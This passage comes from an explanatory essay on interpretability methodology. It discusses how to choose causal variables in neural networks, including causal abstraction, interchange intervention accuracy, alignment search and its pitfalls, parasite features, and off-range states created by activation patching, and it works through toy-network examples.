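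The last row shows why the question matters. Suppose we double neuron a's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. If a is a ReLU unit, the network still gives the same output for every input. But the rescaling changes which directions are at right angles, so the same kind of patch now puts most of the increase into b. (The table gives a in its old units.) The score falls by 2 instead of rising by 1. We would therefore draw opposite conclusions about the same sum from two networks with identical behaviour.

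*But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the general point about cholesterol: the post observes that an intervention on a high-level variable has to translate into interventions on lower-level ones that we can control. In a network, we can check whether the choice of translation matters. A researcher can hold the sum at 4, vary the mix of a and b, and see whether the output moves. If it doesn't, the sum has a definite effect on that output. If it does, the model needs at least one more variable. (Some mixtures may be states that no input produces, which is a separate difficulty.)

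Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, turns this concern into a two-part requirement. The effect of X on Y must be sufficiently definite under the ideal interventions we can conceive, and the intervention actually available must let us identify that effect reasonably unambiguously. The direction in the example fails the first part. The birth-year experiment on Llama illustrates the second, because even if the stored birth year has a definite effect on the answer, patching the least-squares direction was a poor way to find that effect.

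Dong stresses that an intervention is well defined only relative to a particular effect, so we can decide whether to use X as a cause in a given study without deciding whether it is a proper cause in general. Dong also discusses the statistician Paul Holland's stricter view that only treatments, such as drugs and diets, can be causes. An attribute such as race doesn't qualify, because nobody can change it without changing other characteristics of the person. A neuron's value would easily meet that standard, but a concept would be closer to an attribute, because setting it always means setting many numbers that may also have other effects.

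### How coarse should a variable be?

Even when an effect is definite, we can describe its cause in more or less detail. In a standard example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red sees a scarlet card and pecks. "The card was red" seems a better explanation than "the card was scarlet", because any other shade of red would also have made the pigeon peck.

Woodward explains this preference by proportionality. A good causal claim should accurately describe the conditions under which the effect would be different and leave out distinctions that don't affect it. In the thirteen-variable network, this favours "the first pair is unequal" over "H1 is 1 and H2 is 0" as the cause of the output, because swapping the two values would change nothing later in the network.

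Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality doesn't favor red over scarlet as the cause of the pigeon's pecking. A variable needs at least two values, and the example leaves the second one unstated. If the values are scarlet and not scarlet, the variable isn't proportional, because the pigeon also pecks at other reds. But if they are scarlet and cyan, each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect, since the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. This variable satisfies the definition of proportionality just as well as red versus not red.

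An obvious fix is to require that the variable cover all the possibilities, but this can make it too broad to explain much about why the pigeon pecked this time. Under this requirement, red versus not red is a better choice than scarlet versus cyan, which omits purple and green. But the pigeon might also peck if someone gave it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum, so the best choice would be "red card, or food, or tickling, or stimulation".

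Franklin-Hall then considers adding stability, meaning that a causal relation should survive changes in background conditions, but this still doesn't exclude uninformative variables. The long disjunction does seem less stable than the red card alone, because the link from red cards to pecking needs good light and a working visual system, while the disjunction also needs whatever conditions food and tickling require. But we can build those conditions into the variable, for example "red card in good light, or food in moving air". The new variable covers every case and needs no background conditions, so it scores perfectly on all three criteria while being even less informative.

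Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need to restrict which variables can be used. They could require variables to correspond to natural properties, but if we learn from the sciences which properties are natural, we are only copying the scientists' choices. They could also follow the philosopher John Campbell and prefer variables that people can actually manipulate. Another reply to the objection is that context fixes the range of values before proportionality applies. If the pigeon might see a card of any colour, a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan leaves out most of the relevant cases. Tickling isn't a relevant case if nobody is going to tickle the pigeon.

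The reply from context is stronger for a network than for a pigeon, because a researcher can specify the inputs and record every activation they produce. Campbell's proposal helps less, since a program can manipulate any number in the network. But even with a fixed set of inputs, an explanation can be empty. A researcher could define a variable that is 1 when layer 5 is in any state that leads to the answer "Paris", and 0 otherwise. The variable would match the output perfectly across all the inputs, but we would learn from it only that layer 5 was in a state that leads to "Paris".

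### Where the criteria conflict

Woodward argues that some sets of variables are better than others for causal analysis, and that this need not make causation subjective. Once we choose causal explanation as the goal, the system determines which variables serve it. The table applies the main criteria to networks.

| Criterion | What it favours in a network |
|---|---|
| We can set each variable while the others keep their values | Neurons, or a one-to-one recarving of them |
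| We can measure the variable and change it | Anything the program computes, so it excludes little |
| Changing the variable has a definite effect | Units whose parts have the same influence on later layers |
| The grain fits the effect | Directions and concepts over exact neuron values |
| The model is sparse, with few arrows | Units that influence only a few later ones |
| The relations are stable | Units whose effects stay the same across many kinds of prompt |

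Sparse autoencoder features can do well on the last three and still fail the first. The dictionary usually contains more vectors than the activation has numbers, so several combinations of them can produce the same activation. For example, a layer of two neurons might have a dictionary with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (1, 0) contains only the first feature. If a researcher sets the second feature to 1 and leaves the other two unchanged, the activation becomes (1, 1). An autoencoder that uses as few vectors as possible would encode this as the third feature alone, so an intervention meant to change only the second feature has removed the first and added the third.

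A coarser variable can also lack a definite effect. Replacing neurons a and b with their sum is more convenient, but the effect of the sum on the score is ambiguous. Keeping both neurons removes the ambiguity, though the extra detail may be useless for an output that depends only on the sum. A researcher who studies both the score and such an output can't choose one level of detail that suits them equally well.

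In the pair of circuits, sparseness and proportionality both favour the less informative description. The first circuit has six arrows. The second has five if we leave out D1, which has no outgoing arrows. D2 also matches the answer value for value, which neither B1 nor B2 does. By these two criteria, we should prefer a model in which the network computes the answer and then outputs it.

According to Geiger and colleagues, one reason to prefer the first circuit is that it helps predict behaviour on new inputs. Suppose a child has learned the task with shapes and faces and now sees arrows that point up or down. If the child works as the first circuit does, and can feed the arrows into the comparison for the second pair, we should expect correct answers straight away. The one-step circuit gives us less reason to expect this, because it has no separate comparison to feed the arrows into.

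By this standard, a good variable is one the system reuses when the task changes. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers located causal variables in language models using only linear translations. Locating these variables helped the researchers predict how the models would do on variants of a task. One task was to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The models tended to succeed when they matched the new input to a procedure they already had.

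Choosing units by how well they predict doesn't lead to the same kind of unit for every purpose. Geiger and colleagues expect the right limits on translations, such as allowing only linear ones, to differ between kinds of system and between tasks. Some limit is necessary, because without one almost any algorithm that solves a task would count as the one a network uses.

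## Testing a simpler causal model against the network

An algorithm can give the right answer on every input without describing how a network computes that answer. The three-gate circuit from the last section solves the pairs task by comparing the digits within each pair (B1 and B2) and then comparing the two results (C). Another circuit could compare the first digit with the third and the second with the fourth, and then compare those results. For binary digits, the two circuits always agree because each outputs 1 exactly when the input contains an even number of 1s.

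Only interventions can show which circuit, if either, matches what happens inside the network. These tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction, in which a simpler causal model is an abstraction of a detailed one when it correctly predicts the results of matched interventions on the detailed model.

### What counts as a match

Geiger and colleagues define the relation with two translations. One, written τ, turns the values of the network's variables into values of the circuit's variables. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the circuit. The circuit abstracts the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

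τ(run of the network under i) = run of the circuit under ω(i).

We can find out what an intervention does in two ways. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the circuit. Both methods must give the same values for all the circuit's variables.

Researchers usually also want to know where in the network each variable of the simpler model is. A constructive abstraction therefore assigns each of these variables its own group of network variables and a function that computes the variable's value from that group. The groups can't overlap, and some network variables may belong to none. Geiger and colleagues prove that any constructive abstraction combines three simplifications: leaving variables out, merging several variables into one, and merging values.

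### Checking the three-gate circuit

The thirteen-variable network is small enough to check completely. Geiger and colleagues align it with the circuit as follows:

| Circuit variable | Network variables | How to read off the value |
|---|---|---|
| A1 to A4 | X1 to X4 | the same digit |
| B1 | H1 and H2 | 1 if H1 = H2, otherwise 0 |
| B2 | H3 and H4 | 1 if H3 = H4, otherwise 0 |
| C | Y | 1 if Y = 0, otherwise 0 |
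| (none) | K1 to K4 | |

The alignment leaves out the K units, merges H1 and H2 into one variable, and gives the settings (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same meaning, "unequal".

In ordinary runs, H1 and H2 are both 0 if the first two digits are equal, and exactly one of them is 1 if the digits differ. The table therefore gives the correct value of B1 on every input, and the same reasoning applies to B2.

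Next we patch the pair (H1, H2), the pair (H3, H4), or both, with values from other inputs. Each pair can only be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), which makes nine combinations. The later layers use only the sums p = H1 + H2 and q = H3 + H4, so the nine combinations reduce to four cases. The network's output is Y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q), as before.

| p | q | B1 | B2 | Y | C, translated from Y | C, computed by the circuit |
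|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns agree in every row, so the circuit abstracts the network. (This covers only values that some input produces. The translation has no entry for H1 = H2 = 1, for example.)

The rival circuit fails the same test. Let E1 = same(A1, A3) and E2 = same(A2, A4), and take (0,0,0,0) as the base and (1,1,0,0) as the source. E1 is 1 on the base and 0 on the source, so the rival circuit predicts that copying E1 from the source into the base will change the answer to "not the same". But every hidden unit has the same value on both inputs, so patching them changes nothing, and the prediction fails however the circuit is aligned with the hidden units.

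Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure how often they match. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions on which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy.

The alignment above has an IIA of 100%. Suppose a researcher had instead aligned B1 with H1 alone. When the source begins with 0, 1, its pair is unequal but its H1 is 0, so patching H1 doesn't transfer the inequality to the base. Over all 256 combinations of base and source, this alignment gives the predicted output in 176, or 69%. Patching nothing would score 50%, because the base and source have the same value of B1 half the time.

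### Searching for an alignment

In a large trained network, researchers don't know in advance which activations to patch, and the relevant quantity may be encoded along a direction that spans many neurons. They therefore use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers of the same length. To patch a variable, they apply φ to the base and source activations, copy the chosen coordinates from the source's list to the base's, and convert the result back into activations with the inverse of φ. The forward pass then continues from the patched activations.

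Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns φ by gradient descent while keeping the network's weights fixed. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm determines what the patched network should output, and DAS adjusts φ so that the patched network gives that output as often as possible. The researcher decides beforehand how many coordinates each variable gets, and afterwards measures IIA on pairs that weren't used to train φ.

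The original form of DAS searches only over rotations of the activations. The last section's match between a trained network and the three-gate circuit came from such a search.

DAS measures only the output after patching. It doesn't separately check whether the network computes the variable in question or normally uses it, so a good score is evidence for the algorithm only if φ couldn't have produced that score by itself.

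### Why almost any algorithm can fit

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that φ can do just that. If it may be any reversible function, then some φ aligns any given algorithm with any given network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as strings of text do.
2. Different inputs give different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
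3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random real-valued weights almost surely keeps all the information about its input. In practice, language models also seem able to produce every output, although in theory some may be unreachable for a model with a large vocabulary.

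A simplified version of the argument, for an algorithm with one inner variable B, shows why the result holds. Each activation belongs to only one input, so φ can turn it into a pair of numbers: the value of B on that input and the input's place in the list. Patching replaces the value of B in the base's pair with the source's value. If the two values are equal, nothing changes, and the network gives its usual correct answer. If they differ, the new pair belongs to no input, so we can make the inverse of φ map it to an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The algorithm then passes every test even if the network never computes B, because we computed B ourselves when we built φ.

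An unrestricted map can't align the small network with the rival circuit because the network's hidden layers lose information and can't distinguish (0,0,0,0) from (1,1,0,0). If the network carried all four digits forward, such a map could align it with the rival circuit too.

The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They trained a three-layer network on the pairs task, with each item a list of four numbers instead of one digit. With linear maps, IIA for the three-gate circuit fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the separate comparisons are easiest to find early in the network. But with a reversible neural network as the map, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer distinguished the early layers from the third. The most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on an untrained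 network with random weights.

Their other experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, and a task called indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, two friends, Juana and Kristi, find a mango, and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other person's name.

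Only the two larger models tested, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned this task. Yet with non-linear maps, IIA was 100% for untrained models of every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

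The search failed for one algorithm, which copies the first item of the pairs task into a variable and computes the answer from that. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small, since the item seems to be present in the hidden layers. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of learning such maps as a sign of how contrived they are, but that argument fits the copying algorithm better than the experiments on untrained networks, where the search succeeded.

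### The triviality arguments

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem decades earlier. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued against the idea that a physical system implements a computation whenever we can map its states to the computation's states. A rock passes through a series of slightly different states, and we can label them as the successive states of any program we like. On that view, almost everything would implement almost every computation, so saying that a brain implements a particular one would be uninformative.

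David Chalmers and others replied that the mapping must respect causal structure. The system must have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the same way, including in situations that don't arise. This requirement excludes the rock, whose labels only describe what actually happened. Causal abstraction makes the requirement precise, but Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem about alignment maps is an even stronger triviality argument, because it applies to networks that meet the requirement.

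They themselves accept the result. The alignment looks impeccable by interventionist standards, since the algorithm correctly predicts what each matched intervention will do. They conclude that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but that many true claims of implementation explain very little.

Anyone who knows which activation leads to which output can make the network produce whatever an algorithm prescribes. The proof builds this knowledge into the map φ. The resulting control is real, but it gives us no information about how the network behaves when nobody intervenes. If we want the algorithm to explain the network's own behaviour, we need a further condition that such a map would fail.

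### Restricting the maps

The most obvious condition is to allow only linear maps, which can't store an arbitrary table of inputs and answers. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, their IIA stayed low at first and then rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, which suggests that they detect something the model has learned.

Sutter and colleagues share the intuition but say that they can't justify it formally. A researcher who assumes that networks store variables linearly can't use a high linear IIA as evidence that they do. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy, which suggests that the search itself can learn part of the task. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, as some small networks do, a linear search will miss it. But once we allow more complex maps, we have no agreed way to weigh a better score against the added complexity, a problem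 that researchers also argued about for probes and never settled.

Another option is to limit which coordinates a map may mix. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start with coordinates already divided into blocks, one for each concept. They prove that any reversible change within the blocks, however non-linear, preserves every constructive abstraction built on them. Rearranging the coordinates also preserves them, provided we keep track of which concept each coordinate belongs to. Any other reversible change breaks at least one abstraction.

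For example, let x1 and x2 be binary variables for two concepts, and redescribe them as y1, which is 1 if x1 and x2 differ and 0 if they are equal, and y2 = x2. Setting x1 to 0 then means copying y2 into y1, so the intervention no longer sets a variable to a constant. We can use the theorem to tell which redescriptions are harmless once we have the right blocks, but the purpose of an alignment search is to find those blocks.

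### Parasite features

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a search can join two unrelated directions and make them look like one causal variable. Its first example is a thought experiment about English grammar. A competent language model predicts "is" after both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". The example considers the false hypothesis that the subject's gender determines the verb, with "is" for men and "are" for women.

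Suppose one direction in the model controls whether the verb is singular or plural. We add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. The neuron's value is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the value along the number direction is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. We then patch along a line halfway between the neuron's direction and the number direction. As with the sum of two neurons in the last section, each value changes by half the change in their sum.

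| Run | Gender neuron | Number direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "man", no patch | −2 | −1 | is |
| "woman", no patch | 2 | −1 | is |
| "man", patched from "woman" | 0 | 1 | are |
| "woman", patched from "man" | 0 | −3 | is |

Patching from "woman" into "man" makes the verb plural, as the false hypothesis predicts. The two inputs differ in the gender neuron, and the patch turns this difference into movement along the number direction, even though the model itself has no path from gender to the verb.

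Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two classes, with a steering direction, which changes the output. Real models can have such a feature without an artificial neuron, because they carry plenty of information they don't use for the task, as the probing experiments on tense showed.

They also prove that a linear map can always build such a feature if the two directions aren't parallel and the classes are far enough apart. Suppose that the classes lie at least 2d apart along the discriminative direction. Along the steering direction, every normal state lies within m of zero, and a state must pass a threshold s on either side to fix the output. The map may have to move a state by m + s, so it must magnify the difference between the classes by up to (m + s)/2d. It magnifies differences within a class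 by the same factor, and these mustn't push a state across the threshold. The condition is therefore

(largest difference within a class) × (m + s)/2d < (smallest distance from a normal state to the threshold).

A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations, the maps that DAS normally uses.

In experiments with the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the researchers found a feature that seemed to make the verb depend on gender. The maps were rotations followed by a linear change to two coordinates. This hypothesis is too implausible for the result to mislead anyone, but their second case is more worrying.

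When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the units to the tens. A benchmark for interpretability methods lists this carry as a plausible variable in language models. If a search has found the carry, patching it from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99% of two-digit additions correctly, but searches using rotations alone had failed to find the carry. A search using the slightly more flexible maps found it.

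To test whether the model used the two-dimensional subspace the search had found, they removed it from layer 20. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average. Of the hundred possible pairs of final digits, 45 need a carry, so losing the carry altogether should have caused far more errors. They acknowledge that later parts of a model can sometimes make up for a removed component, so the small drop is strong evidence but not proof that the model doesn't use the subspace.

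Two other results support their reading. They mapped the outputs across the subspace and found that one diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without, while moving along the other changed the answer by 10. In a genuine case, where the subject's number determines the verb, the two directions were aligned. They could also use the difference between carry and no carry to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which would be hard to explain if they had found the variable the model uses to carry.

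The diagnosis depends on knowing that the two directions are causally unrelated, which the paper doesn't formally define. We know from English grammar that gender and verb number are unrelated in this sense, but for the carry we have only the geometry and the removal test. A researcher studying a less familiar task might not know which directions should be related.

### New inputs and untrained networks

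A table of memorised answers should fail on inputs that aren't in it. When the 2025 team trained a map for indirect object identification on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. Testing on new names therefore exposes some of the maps that scored perfectly on familiar names. But many of the team's maps worked on new examples of the ordinary kind, which simple memorisation can't explain.

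Parasite features pass this test more easily. The gender and carry features worked on held-out data because the two directions keep their roles from one sentence or sum to the next. Geiger and colleagues say the algorithm should help predict behaviour on new versions of the task, as in the example of the child who sees arrows for the first time. This test is harder and better shows whether an explanation is useful, but someone has to decide which new versions a genuine variable should work on.

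*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends guarding against false positives by rerunning the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If there are 20 copies and the trained network scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to track the people's emotions. The standard analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

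Comparison with an untrained model would have stopped anyone from drawing conclusions from the eight-layer maps on Pythia, since untrained models also scored 100%. It would not necessarily catch a parasite feature. A model has a direction that controls verb number because it has learned English, so an untrained copy would probably score worse, which would seem to confirm the false hypothesis. A better control for this error is to run the same search on the same trained network with an absurd algorithm, such as one that makes verbs depend on gender. If that search also succeeds, its success with the carry is weak evidence.

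### How precise is the score?

IIA is an average over a sample of interventions, but papers usually give it without a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, supplies one. To estimate the score to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, a researcher needs at least

ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

interventions. For 95% confidence, that is 738 interventions for a margin of five percentage points and about 18,400 for one point. The formula assumes that the researcher fixes the number in advance. Someone who checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good needs intervals that allow for this, and Asiaee provides those too. Versions that adapt to the variance of the results needed 10 to 30 times fewer interventions in the experiments.

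Asiaee also stresses that a score means little until we know which interventions it averages over. If a test swaps each high-level variable with probability 0.1, most interventions change little. With probability 0.5, the test is much more severe. Two papers can therefore correctly report different IIAs for the same explanation if they use different probabilities.

Better statistics can show that an apparent difference between two methods is noise, but not that an explanation is right. Even a perfect score on an untrained network would have a very narrow confidence interval.

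### Several explanations for one network

Even a perfect and precise score doesn't rule out other explanations. A circuit that computes the answer in one step and then copies it to the output also has an IIA of 100% on the thirteen-variable network if we align its single inner variable with K1 to K4. This description is consistent with the three-gate circuit, but it tells us almost nothing about how the network computes the answer.

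*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that Méloux and colleagues searched toy networks exhaustively in 2025 and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks. Many remained after they kept only explanations that were both faithful and minimal, so a preference for simplicity doesn't always single out one explanation. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) describe the relation they found as many-to-many, meaning that several algorithms can fit one part of a network and several parts can fit one algorithm.

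When a network's score is imperfect, we also have to choose how to describe the mismatch. Suppose a network matches the three-gate circuit except for one pair of unequal items, which it treats as equal. We could say that it runs the circuit but misrepresents that pair, or that it perfectly runs an algorithm with the exception built in. Geiger and colleagues observe that the algorithm with the exception fits better, but that the simpler one may explain more and predict better elsewhere.

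One remedy is to test more kinds of intervention. Each added kind can rule out rival explanations, and any explanation that has already failed stays ruled out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers report every explanation that still fits, rather than just whichever one their search returned.

Sun and Toneva try to determine whether two networks share an algorithm without naming that algorithm. They alter parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether each network's activations are more similar to those of its own altered versions than to those of the other network. The resulting score ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the comparison can't distinguish the two networks.

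The method scores the resemblance between two networks by how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into the other's. The researchers tested it on networks they had built to detect whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks that sorted the list in different ways averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with networks that counted. On indirect object identification, Pythia and GPT-2 models averaged 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. If a small model shares its algorithm with a large one, researchers can study the small one instead. But because the method uses a linear transformation, it too depends on an assumption about how networks store information.

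## Interventions that push a network outside its normal states

An SCM lets us set any variable to any value, but a network that computes all its activations from one input never reaches most combinations of values. For example, at least one of H1 and H2 is 0 on every input in the thirteen-variable network, but a researcher can still set both to 1 and leave H3 and H4 at 0.

K1 and K3 then become 2, and the output is 2 − 0.99 × 2 = 0.02, which means "not the same". The three-gate circuit predicts "same", because a pair counts as equal under Geiger and colleagues' alignment whenever its two hidden units match. This doesn't refute their claim that the circuit abstracts the network, because that claim covers only values that some input produces.

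We could instead change the reading so that the first pair counts as equal only when H1 + H2 = 0. This changes nothing on ordinary inputs and makes the circuit correctly predict "not the same" for the odd state, but it fails for larger values. If H1 is 200, H3 is 1, and H2 and H4 are 0, both pairs count as unequal, so the circuit predicts "same". But the output is 199 − 198 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "not the same". The weights of −0.99 work for digits of 0 and 1, and the task doesn't require them to work for 200.

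An off-range activation is an internal state that no input in the range considered would produce. Ordinary patching can create one even when each value comes from a normal run. For example, if the base is (0,1,0,0) and the source is (1,0,0,0), patching H1 alone makes H1 and H2 both 1, a combination that no input in the range produces.

### Modularity

Overwriting H1 leaves every other line of the program unchanged. SCMs assume this modularity, but philosophers disagree about how widely it holds. *What Is a Mechanism?* (Woodward, 2002) makes it part of the definition of a mechanism, requiring that it be possible in principle to change how one component behaves without changing how the others do. Woodward concludes that if every change to one supposed component also changes another, we have divided the mechanism into the wrong parts.

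Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues that many causal systems aren't modular. In a toaster, moving a lever pushes the rack open and breaks the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing can move the rack alone while the toaster is intact. Cartwright also imagines a device that works only in a vacuum, inside a seal that prevents anyone from reaching one stage without disturbing all of them. If causation required modularity, either nobody could build this device or its stages wouldn't cause one another, and Cartwright finds both conclusions odd.

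These examples challenge a specific version of modularity, in which every effect has its own cause that can set it to any value. Woodward replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that interventionism doesn't require anyone to be able to carry out the intervention, only that there be a definite answer to what would happen if it occurred. This reply works better for the seal than for the bolts. We can imagine unbolting the rack, but Cartwright regards the bolts as part of what makes the toaster's causal laws hold, so without them we would be asking about a different machine.

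A later example of Cartwright's, the carburettor, resembles a transformer more closely. The shape of the carburettor's chamber determines several of its causal laws, so an engineer who redesigns the chamber to change one law changes the others too. Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, answers that we can overrule an equation without altering its parameters. For example, two falling objects both accelerate at g, and nobody can change g for only one of them. But catching one sets its acceleration to 0 while the other keeps accelerating at g.

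Each transformer layer uses the same MLP weights at every position in the text, so editing those weights changes the equation at every position. Patching the MLP's output at one position overrides a single equation and leaves the weights unchanged. The variables of a forward pass are therefore modular under patching, but not under changes to the weights.

Modularity also matters in a dispute about the causal Markov condition, the probabilistic assumption that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us more information about it. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argue that this condition is implicit in the idea that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. They restated the argument in response to Cartwright in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics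 to method*, still considers the proof invalid. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) agrees that it is invalid as stated. It argues that reformulating modularity would make the argument valid, but doubts that the result would offer much new insight. The dispute matters little for the activations in a deterministic forward pass, because their direct causes fix their values completely and leave nothing more to learn about them.

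### What training leaves undetermined

A relation counts as causal if it holds under some interventions, even if it fails under others. Woodward's example is a spring, whose restoring force is proportional to its extension until someone stretches it too far.

The equations of a network have no such limit, since a computer can multiply and add any numbers we supply. But the simpler model can fail, as the three-gate circuit did when H1 and H2 were both 1. Training adjusts the later layers only on states that the training inputs produce. The later layers' response to any other state is a by-product of those adjustments, and may have little to do with how the network normally works.

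We can always change one variable in a network's code and leave the rest alone. But the result is evidence about the network's normal behavior only if the later layers process the altered state as they would a normal one, and they may not.

Woodward draws a related distinction between interventions that may set any value and interventions that must be possible in some substantive sense. Suppose a variable for an animal's species can be "lizard", "kitten" or "raven". We can write an equation from species to body temperature and compute the effect of changing "raven" to "lizard", but we have no coherent idea of what changing a raven into a lizard would involve. A comparable restriction for networks would allow only states that some input produces, which would rule out much of current practice.

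### How often patched states leave the normal range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that patching individual coordinates will create abnormal states for almost any shape that the normal states can form. Their simplest case has two neurons, and the normal states for one class of input fill a disc of radius r. We take the first coordinate from a source state and the second from a base state. If the source lies u₁ from the centre along the first axis and the base lies v₂ from it along the second, then

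(distance of the patched state from the centre)² = u₁² + v₂².

Each of the two distances can be as large as r, so the patched state can lie up to √2·r, or about 1.41r, from the centre. Only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem, because every combination of allowed coordinates is also allowed.

The theorem guarantees that some patches leave the normal range if we try enough of them, but not that most do. If the states are spread evenly over the disc and we choose the base and source independently, about 9.5% of patched states fall outside it.

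Grant and colleagues then looked for the same effect in practice by testing three methods: adding the average difference between two classes of activation, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and a variant of DAS. They compared the altered states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the same distance measured among natural states. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods, since an unusual state may still have the effect that a normal one would.

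### Harmless and harmful departures

The thirteen-variable network has a harmless off-range state in which H1 and H2 are each 0.5 and H3 and H4 are 0. No binary input produces this state, but the later layers use only the sum of H1 and H2, so they respond exactly as they would to 1 and 0, and the output is 0.01. In general, adding v to a layer's activations h leaves the next layer's weighted sums unchanged if Wv = 0, where W is the matrix of weights between the two layers, because then W(h + v) = Wh. Such changes form the null space of W.

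Whether a departure from the network's normal states is harmless depends on the claim being tested. The state (0.5, 0.5) is harmless for testing the claim that the network responds to the sum of H1 and H2, but not for testing the claim that it checks whether H1 equals H2, because the output in that state contradicts the second claim.

To show how a departure can mislead, Grant and colleagues built a small network with four inputs, a to d, and three hidden units:

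- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two normal states. A researcher who wants to turn B into A adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State (a, b, c, d) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
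| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| B patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, but in one of them the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive in every normal state. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. The patch therefore appears successful without showing how the network normally produces A.

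They also report that the effect disappears if we move the patched state to the nearest point between the two normal A states, which they take to confirm that the departure from normal states caused it. The test is less clear than it seems. The network gives the nearest point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), a score of 0, which means B. But this point is the average of the two A states, and an average of normal states need not be a normal state, so the failure is little evidence about how the network recognises A.

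A hidden pathway can also stay unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a number from elsewhere in the context can push the answer towards a third class, C. By the network's equations, an unpatched run gives C only if that number exceeds 1.25, but after the patch that activates unit 3, 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested the patch only in contexts with lower numbers would see the expected answer, A, and miss the change.

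### Keeping patched states close to normal ones

Grant and colleagues' remedy is to add a penalty when training the alignment map. For each patch, they collect natural states in which the high-level variables have the values that the patched state is supposed to have, and average them. If ĥ is the patched state and h* is this average, the penalty is

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*).

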